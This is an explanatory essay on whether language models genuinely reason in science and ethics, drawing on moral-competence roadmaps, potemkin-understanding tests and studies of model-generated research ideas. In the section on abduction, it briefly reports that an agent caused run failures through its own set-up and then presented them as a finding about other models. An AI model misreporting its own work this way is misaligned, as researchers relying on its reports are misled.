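# Whether language models can do genuine scientific and moral reasoning

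## What counts as scientific and moral reasoning, and how language models answer

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People now ask them for hypotheses, explanations of experimental results and advice on moral problems, and many readers rate the answers as highly as an expert's. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some hold that a model that consistently produces sound hypotheses and sensible advice is reasoning, whatever goes on inside it. Others suspect that it copies the form of the human reasoning in its training data and will fail on unfamiliar problems. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use "reasoning" and "genuine" in different senses.

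### How a language model produces an answer

Language models are first trained to predict text. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers feed the network text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues text well but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

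In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one form, people judge answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, the reward depends on a check that a program can run, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running code the model wrote. Most moral questions have no known solution to compare with, so developers have to rely more on people's opinions of what a good answer looks like.

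Reasoning models grew out of a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or just asked them to think step by step, according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. Developers then trained models to work step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This text becomes part of the model's input, so earlier steps can influence later ones, though how much they do is disputed. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a chain of thought reports what actually produced the answer.

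The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which one model justified a wrong answer to a riddle as fluently as another justified the right one. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and explained every line, including that the cube is white but looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its chain of thought, rejected the pencil and the candle because they have little to do with being up high or drowning, and answered "coffee bean".

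An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions and see their results. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or "harness". *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's request to a tool such as a search engine or a simulated laboratory, adds the result to the conversation history, and repeats these steps until a stopping condition holds. An agent's success therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and an experimenter who wants to assess the model has to separate its contribution from the scaffold's.

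In late 2026 the strongest agents are excellent at well-defined problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave them 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right. In mathematics, agents have solved problems as famous as the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Agents are weaker on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research institute Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A failure by a model from 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

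### The parts of scientific reasoning

Chandra and colleagues point out that before a physicist can calculate a checkable answer, someone has to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations. Scientific reasoning in this wider sense includes forming hypotheses, deriving tests from them, weighing the evidence, comparing explanations and revising beliefs, and a problem from the teaching laboratory involves all five.

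A student must identify a white salt. Silver nitrate solution produces a white precipitate, which points to a chloride, and a grain of the salt turns a flame yellow, as sodium does. The obvious hypothesis is sodium chloride, ordinary table salt. But a trace of sodium from a fingertip is enough to colour a flame, and strong yellow light hides the pale violet of potassium, so the salt could also be potassium chloride with a little sodium contamination. The student can test this second hypothesis by looking at the flame through blue cobalt glass, which absorbs the yellow light. Through the glass, a flame with potassium in it should look violet, while a flame with only sodium in it should show no violet. The prediction of no violet is a null hypothesis in the sense of a substantive claim that an expected effect will be absent.

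The student has by now used more than one type of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which its author revised in 2025, gives the usual division:

- **Deduction** guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. All potassium salts show violet through the glass; this is a potassium salt; so it will show violet.
- **Induction** rests purely on statistics. Of the unlabelled jars in this storeroom, 96% have held table salt; this is one of the jars; so it probably holds table salt.
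- **Abduction** goes from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The flame is yellow and the precipitate white; sodium chloride would explain both; so the salt is sodium chloride.

New information can easily undo an abduction, whereas a valid deduction holds as long as its premises do. The student who remembers eating crisps before the flame test should be less sure that the sample contains sodium, because salt from the crisps could have coloured the flame.

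Textbooks state abduction as a rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. Philosophers have found two weaknesses in this rule. First, "best" usually refers to virtues such as simplicity, generality and coherence with established theory, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of these. Second, if the true explanation is not among the candidates, following the rule leads to what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", as when a student who never thinks of potassium chooses sodium for good reasons.

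Agents can make this mistake too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

In other cases, the discovery is a hypothesis that no one had yet proposed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet instead of concluding that the theory was false, and observers soon found Neptune. The term "abduction" comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it for generating hypotheses in this way. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, notes that the idea of a best explanation does not occur in Peirce's writings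 on the subject. Modern philosophers use the word for justifying a hypothesis. Language models might well be better at either generating or justifying hypotheses than at the other. A long list of plausible hypotheses is evidence that a model can generate them, but little evidence that it can choose among them when the results come in.

Belief revision means changing one's confidence in a hypothesis when evidence bears on it. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the student starts with even odds between sodium chloride and potassium chloride (all figures here are invented). The white precipitate is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds. A yellow flame is certain with sodium and happens half the time with a potassium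 salt that someone has handled, so seeing one moves the odds to 2 to 1 for sodium. Then the student sees violet through the blue glass. The chance of that is 2% with sodium chloride, from misreading the color, and 90% with potassium chloride. The odds for sodium chloride fall to 2 to 45, which makes potassium chloride about 96% likely. A student who sees violet and still answers "sodium chloride" has ignored the decisive evidence.

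Ríos-García and colleagues built a simulated laboratory for nearly the same exercise. Their agents add reagents, run flame tests and try to name the unknown metal ions in a solution. The number of candidates ranges from three to five in the easiest version to fifteen or more in the hardest, where some have similar reactions and the sample is too small to waste on unhelpful tests. The researchers label each step in an agent's record as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and then trace which steps depend on which. They can then see when an observation led to no update, even if the agent ends up naming the right ion.

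### The parts of moral reasoning

Moral reasoning also goes from facts to a conclusion, but the conclusion is about what someone should do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, break it into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing the considerations when they conflict, and recommending a reasonable action that is consistent with that weighing.

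Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday morning. On Friday night her father, who lives alone, rings to say that he fell on the stairs. He insists that he is fine, but he asks her twice what day it is. The promise, the fall and the repeated question are morally relevant features, facts that count for or against an action, unlike the colour of the removal van. The next step is to identify the considerations these features raise. Confusion after a fall may mean a head injury, which is a strong reason to act tonight. The promise gives the friend a claim on her Saturday, and her father's insistence gives her some reason to respect his wishes. The considerations are then weighed, and a possible head injury counts for more than a late start to a house move. Zhu and Lazar allow for people who weigh with or without general principles. A recommendation that fits this weighing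 would be to get her father to a doctor at once and to ring the friend, because the promise still counts for something. An answer that put the father's safety first but advised visiting him on Sunday would get the earlier steps right and the recommendation wrong.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide the ability into five parts. The fifth is recognising gaps in the information, which Zhu and Lazar don't list separately. It could be the most useful part in this case, since it would mean asking whether he hit his head or whether a neighbour has a key.

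Researchers usually put such problems to a model as vignettes, short written cases that elicit a moral judgement. Kilov and colleagues object that many tests use prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features, so a model never has to pick them out from irrelevant details. Answers are also harder to score than in the salt problem, where the instructor knows the salt's identity, because two thoughtful people can weigh a promise against a parent's wishes differently without either making a mistake. Some tests therefore compare a model's verdict with people's verdicts. Others score the reasoning against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions that the father lives alone". A second language model, called a model judge, often does the scoring. The results then depend on the quality of the rubric and the judge as well as on the model being tested.

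### Three senses of "genuine"

In the least demanding sense, a model reasons genuinely if it performs reliably. Performance means producing right or acceptable outputs on a task, and reliability means continuing to do so across many problems, including new ones. A single success or failure is weak evidence of reliability because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes, the format of a prompt or a limit on the output can by itself affect the result.

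A more demanding sense of reasoning requires competence, which means producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them right. A student who copies "potassium chloride" from a neighbour's notebook performs as well as one who looked through the blue glass, but does not show the same competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes the same distinction in ethics, between morally acceptable outputs and the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling competence from an imitation of its surface form the "facsimile problem". To address it, experimenters can alter a detail that should change the answer, or one that should not, and check whether the answer changes. They can also read an agent's record or look inside the network. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026)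 proposes cross-examination, on the theory that a facsimile should fail when particular steps of its argument are challenged.

The most demanding sense requires understanding or feeling behind the output. In science, this would mean grasping why the violet flame points to potassium, as well as drawing that conclusion. In ethics, it would mean caring what happens to the father. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Most experiments test only for reliability and right reasons. Whether models understand or feel anything is mainly a philosophical question, because the answer depends on what one takes understanding and feeling to be.

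People also disagree about how much the reasons matter once the outputs are reliable. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell partly agreed in the same essay. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though nobody can spell out the statistical associations it relies on. But Mitchell also wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where nobody can verify each result. A chemist can repeat the flame test, but the woman deciding about her father on Friday night has no such check and must rely mostly on the quality of the reasons.

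## The argument that fluent answers do not prove the ability

A language model that writes good reasons may or may not be responding to them. Sceptics have built an argument on this gap, and it applies to chemistry as much as to moral advice:

1. The training data contain countless examples of good scientific and moral prose, from textbook solutions to advice columns.
2. A system could learn the form of this prose without responding to the reasons in it.
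3. Such a system would often write answers as good as those of a system that does respond to reasons.
4. Therefore good prose alone cannot tell the two systems apart.

A person can accept this argument and still think that models reason well, as long as they have evidence beyond how good the answers sound. Hardly anyone disputes that the training data contain examples of reasoning. People disagree about whether a system could learn only the form of reasoning from them, and how long it could keep up the imitation.

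### Where the argument comes from

In his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in a typed conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Whenever the human types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could discuss head injuries very well, but the programmers did all the thinking about them. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

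Block accepted that nobody could build the machine. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as simply the ability to hold a sensible conversation, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The example does not show that any actual system is an imitator. Block's machine searches a list of conversations, whereas a language model computes each token from its weights and produces many sentences that nobody has written before.

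In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, as *Agentic Large Language Models* retells it, two people marooned on different islands write to each other through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus listens in until it knows which messages tend to follow which, then starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the world that the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from linguistic form alone. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

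Whether reasoning requires meaning in this sense is a separate philosophical question. The story also contains the prediction that imitation will fail when a request goes beyond the patterns in the data. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, but this is no longer a good test of the prediction because their training data include a great deal of such advice. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. A useful test now needs a request with no ready answer in the training data.

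A model trained only on form can also learn more than form. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although it was given only moves, the model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed too. The model had therefore learned something about the game itself, not only which moves tend to follow which. The experiment doesn't refute the premise that a system *could* learn form alone, but it makes it risky to assume that a particular model has done so.

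The names researchers use can lead people to credit a program with too much. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found the claim of understanding convincing. Melanie Mitchell has applied the warning to current AI, and Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to replace the term "reasoning traces" with "intermediate computations". A neutral name avoids assuming that a program has an ability, but researchers still have to find out whether it does.

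In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for its use on a particular occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the same distinction. Researchers often attribute a person's good performance to an underlying competence. Before doing the same for a language model, they have to show that the model has that competence, because it could have produced the same performance in another way.

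### How much a polished answer should count

Good prose is still some evidence of competence, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Take the salt problem again, in which a student has to tell table salt from potassium chloride with a trace of sodium. A model writes a polished explanation that covers the yellow flame, the violet it hides and the blue glass. Suppose the odds between competence and imitation are even to begin with. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.) A competent model would write an answer this good 95% of the time. An imitator has plenty of textbook pages to draw on and would manage it 90% of the time. Then:

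odds of competence = 1 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, a probability of 51%

The polished answer has moved the probability by about one percentage point. Next the examiner changes a detail. The student looked at the flame through ordinary window glass, not blue cobalt glass, and saw no violet. Does this rule out potassium? Textbooks teach that no violet through the glass means no potassium, and an imitator will tend to repeat this. But window glass lets the yellow light through, and the yellow would still hide any violet, so the observation settles nothing. If a competent model gets this right 90% of the time and an imitator 30%, a correct answer gives:

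odds of competence = 1.06 × 0.90 / 0.30 ≈ 3.17, a probability of 76%

A competent model is slightly less likely to pass the second test than the first, but the second test is far more informative because an imitator usually fails it. The test can easily lose this advantage if someone posts the window-glass question online with a full solution and the next model trains on it. An imitator might then pass 85% of the time, and a correct answer would raise the probability that the model is competent only to 53%.

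More tests help if they are different enough. Passing three independent tests as good as this one would raise the probability to about 97%, but three questions that a model can answer with the same trick give little more evidence than one. The starting odds also matter. After the polished answer and one passed test, a sceptic who began at 10% would be at 26%, and an enthusiast who began at 90% would be at 97%. Two careful readers of the same results can therefore still disagree, and only further informative tests will bring their estimates closer.

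### Moral tests that an imitator should fail

In ethics, the fullest plan for such tests is *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers, Arianna Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published in Nature in February 2026. They examine how to test a model for moral competence, as opposed to good performance. Their reason is practical, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. Before a hospital relies on a model to allocate organ transplants, it needs some assurance about cases nobody has checked. Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

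Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to proving that a model has the ability. One is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling competence from imitation. It is acute in ethics because the moral test questions that experts have written are on the internet, together with commentary on their answers. Many of these questions also come from psychology, where researchers designed them to expose human biases, and a language model may have different weaknesses. Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar questions designed so that a model will fail if it guesses what the questioner wants to hear. *Moral evaluations*, a set of university course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, illustrates the idea with two chess positions that look almost the same. Moving one pawn has completely changed the tactical situation, but a player who goes by general appearance will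 treat the positions alike.

In the roadmap's example, a man's father donates sperm for artificial insemination so that the man and his wife can have a child. The man who raises the child as its father is then also its genetic half-brother. Described this way, the family resembles a case of incest, which is almost always condemned in the training data. But the usual objections to incest, such as coercion, deceit or inbreeding, need not apply if all the adults consent and the wife is not genetically related to the donor. A model that relies on the resemblance is liable to judge the donation wrong anyway, and to give reasons that apply to incest but not to this case.

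Moore and Gottlieb present two versions of a story in which a man is infertile without knowing it, and he and his wife want a child. In the first, his father insists on having intercourse with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's explicit consent. The genetic ties are identical, so a model that reacts only to them should condemn both. A model that approves of the second version has passed a harder test, but it may just be reacting to words like "licensed" and "consent". A third version could check this by keeping the clinic and the paperwork but having the husband sign a form he couldn't read. Each shortcut that a critic can name suggests another version, so even a clever case proves little on its own.

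Another obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a moral question and their importance depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine as part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose building test questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model's answer should change when the surprise party is added and stay the same when the day changes. The test needs both kinds of detail to catch models that never change their answer as well as models that change it in response to any new detail.

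They also want testers to vary the wording and format of each question, because small changes can alter a model's answer. In one experiment they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice and when it asked for a brief open reply. The underlying worry in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

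The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so an answer that one tester considers wrong may be accepted elsewhere. UAB Reporter notes that no clever test can solve this problem, and that Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a related difficulty with the models, which can argue from several incompatible moral perspectives depending on the prompt. If a verdict changes between prompts, the experimenter has to work out whether the model misread the case or answered from another perspective.

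May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His roadmap supports only the claim that the usual tests could not show such competence even if a model had it. Researchers have since begun to run more demanding tests. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, nine models defended their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. They did this well enough that Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert rejected, for those dilemmas, the hypothesis that a model's argument collapses when someone challenges its individual steps. This is evidence against crude imitation, but weaker evidence against sophisticated imitation, because the challenges were standard critical questions from argumentation theory and the training data contain many examples of people answering similar questions.

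### Potemkin understanding

Asking a model to use an idea it has just explained can also expose imitation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) began by asking why exams work for people. Most people who can define a haiku can also recognise one, and those who misunderstand the definition tend to make consistent mistakes. Someone who believes the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question will reveal the error. A short exam can therefore stand in for the far larger number of questions an examiner could have asked.

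The researchers made this precise. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions with this property:

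if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Only people who understand the concept answer every keystone question correctly. This guarantee covers only the human interpretations in F_h. A language model might hold an interpretation that no human does, one that agrees with f\* on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Applied to exams, the sceptics' argument is that a perfect score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, unless the two misunderstand concepts in the same ways.

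To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were in common use in 2024 and early 2025. The keystone question asked each model to define a concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then classified examples, generated an example that met certain constraints, and edited an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The researchers counted errors only where the model had defined the concept correctly.

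| Task after a correct definition | Errors, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Generate an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification result as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. Guessing would get half the answers wrong, so 0.55 means an error rate of 27.5%. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged whether its own words rhymed.

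A separate test looked for this kind of inconsistency. A model produced either an example or a counterexample of a concept, then had to say in a new query which of the two it was. Averaged over nine models, the second answer contradicted what the model had been trying to produce about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Some models were therefore mostly consistent even when they were wrong, which looks more like an ordinary misconception than a façade of understanding.

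The study's weak point is its assumption that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it. Many students can recite a definition of Pareto optimality (an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off) and then fail to apply it, so a correct definition may not be good evidence of understanding in humans either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found that the models' later answers improved only modestly. But their claim that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes rests on examples of the models' failures, not on scores from a human comparison group. The study gives adequate evidence that these models could define a concept without being able to use it. Its error rates are out of date, because every model it tested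 is at least a generation or two behind those of late 2026.

### Why failures can mislead as well

A model's failure on a test doesn't prove that it lacks an ability, just as success doesn't prove that it has one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that psychologists apply the distinction between competence and performance in both directions. A student who cheats succeeds without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about success without competence. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else may have caused it.

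A model's score can depend on the format of the question as well as on the ability being tested. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Another is to measure directly which of the two it assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the direct measurement gave different and often better results, which suggests that the question also tested the ability to talk about grammar. Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the conditions are unequal. In one comparison, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

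A model may also need more computation than the experimenter allows. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many steps as the experimenter chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few steps it preferred "jars", and after more steps it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Similarly, the pilot experiment at Epoch AI went wrong because GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low.

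In the salt example, suppose a competent model fails the window-glass question 10% of the time and an imitator fails it 70% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability of competence from 51% to 13%. Now suppose a strict word limit leaves little room for the explanation, and a competent model fails 60% of the time and an imitator 80%. A failure then lowers the probability only to 44%.

A model's defenders could explain away any failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that is hard to settle. Webb and colleagues found that models could match average human performance on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which suggested that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in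 the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Such an excuse is reasonable if it leads to a test. If counting is the problem, giving the models an interpreter should remove most of the difference. If it doesn't, the sceptics have the better explanation.

The same approach helps test whether the models in the potemkin results failed because they answered too quickly. More room to reason was evidently not enough to solve the problem at the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought first, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying examples, about the same at generating them and worse at editing them. For the brittleness that worries Haas and colleagues, researchers can check whether a model goes wrong only in formats that add some difficulty unrelated to ethics. That difficulty can't explain the brittleness if changing the day of the week also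 changes the model's verdict.

### Why pure imitation is an unlikely explanation

Block's machine succeeds because its list covers every possible conversation, which no real list could do. If a person has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible conversations after 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that keeps answering well on varied new cases must therefore use a more compact method than looking up answers. The open problems in mathematics that agents have solved, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, are new cases in the strictest sense, because the agents had no solution to copy.

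This reply rules out a lookup table, but a model could still lack competence and rely on a few thousand rules of thumb, such as recommending a doctor whenever an old person falls. Such rules take up little space, cover an enormous number of cases and fail only when a case departs from the usual pattern. Success on new questions is strong evidence against memorised answers, but it is evidence against rules of thumb only if the questions include cases where the rules give the wrong answer.

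Millière and Rathkopf use a lookup table to explain what they mean by competence. A system that has memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a sum that is missing from the table. A network that has learned a general method of adding is competent, even if no human adds that way. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny this merely because the method is not human. They define competence as the capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, and they look for a strategy that is robust and general. Haas and colleagues also require that the right considerations produce the answer. For addition the two requirements are nearly the same, since any general method has to respond to the numbers. In ethics a model could meet the first requirement but not the second, if it reliably predicted what decent people would approve of without giving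 any weight to their reasons.

Imitation and competence can also coexist. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised answers and then formed a general method, but the memorised answers kept interfering until a later stage of training removed them. At the intermediate stage, there was no single answer to whether a network could add or had only memorised sums. A large language model might likewise reason about some moral questions and recite stock advice on others, so its performance on one kind would be weak evidence about the other.

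### Judging people by what they say

We also judge whether people understand something by what they say, without inspecting their neurons. Lupyan (2025) makes a version of this point in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objecting to linguists who deny that models have mastered basic linguistic structure because the models cannot draw a correct syntax tree. Lupyan's five-year-old cannot draw one either but is a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" Lupyan writes, adding that it insults the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT every week to suppose that they cannot tell competent language from parroting.

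Fluent answers are persuasive evidence that a model knows a language, because using a language well is most of what it means to know it. Scientific and moral reasoning also require responding to reasons, and a reader can easily miss when this is missing from a well-written answer. The same words can also be weaker evidence of ability from a model than from a person. People have not read most of the internet, and teachers know from long experience how people misunderstand things. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that an examiner can justifiably infer so much from a few answers because human misunderstandings are predictable.

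But the comparison with people limits how sceptical a critic can reasonably be. If a model passes tests varied and unfamiliar enough to satisfy an examiner about a person, a critic who still doubts its ability should be able to point to a relevant difference. Mancoridis and colleagues could point to one when GPT-4o contradicted its own examples. People also don't rely on fluent answers alone to judge each other when much is at stake. A medical student who writes an excellent essay on head injuries still has to examine patients under supervision before she is allowed to treat them on her own.

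## Scientists' ratings of hypotheses and research ideas written by models

Until somebody carries out a new research idea, the best evidence of its quality is usually the opinion of people who know the field, so researchers have asked scientists to rate models' ideas. High ratings show performance, but they are weaker evidence of competence, because an idea can read well and still fail when somebody tries it.

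### Experts found a model's ideas more novel

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from a model and from experts. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced language models. 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting language models, because such projects need few resources. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the competing ideas. It read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to disguise its source. In a small check, experts guessed the source correctly 50% of the time.

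The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, and the difference held up in three different analyses of the 298 reviews. The model's ideas scored a little lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and a little higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model therefore outscored fairly ordinary ideas by good researchers. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them in half, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for reviewers at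 a major AI conference. An average over a hundred reviews can still be informative, but one reviewer's opinion of one idea is weak evidence of its quality. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with their excitement (0.85, where 1 is perfect) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the earlier study. Of these ideas, 24 were by the model and 19 by experts. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

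| Score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before and after | Change | Experts' ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each project counted once. When each review counted separately, the experts' lead was significant on every measure except novelty. Counting each project once is the better analysis, because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study gives good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared,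 but only weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and many had assumed that the method would work. One called an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods hardly improved on simpler ones. For example, a technique called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. Finished experiments also made it easier to notice missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

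Part of the appeal of the model's ideas came from experiments that were too expensive to run. The model often proposed recruiting native speakers or other experts to rate large numbers of outputs, and in six projects the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result. Careless work on the model's ideas is also unlikely to explain the result, because reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

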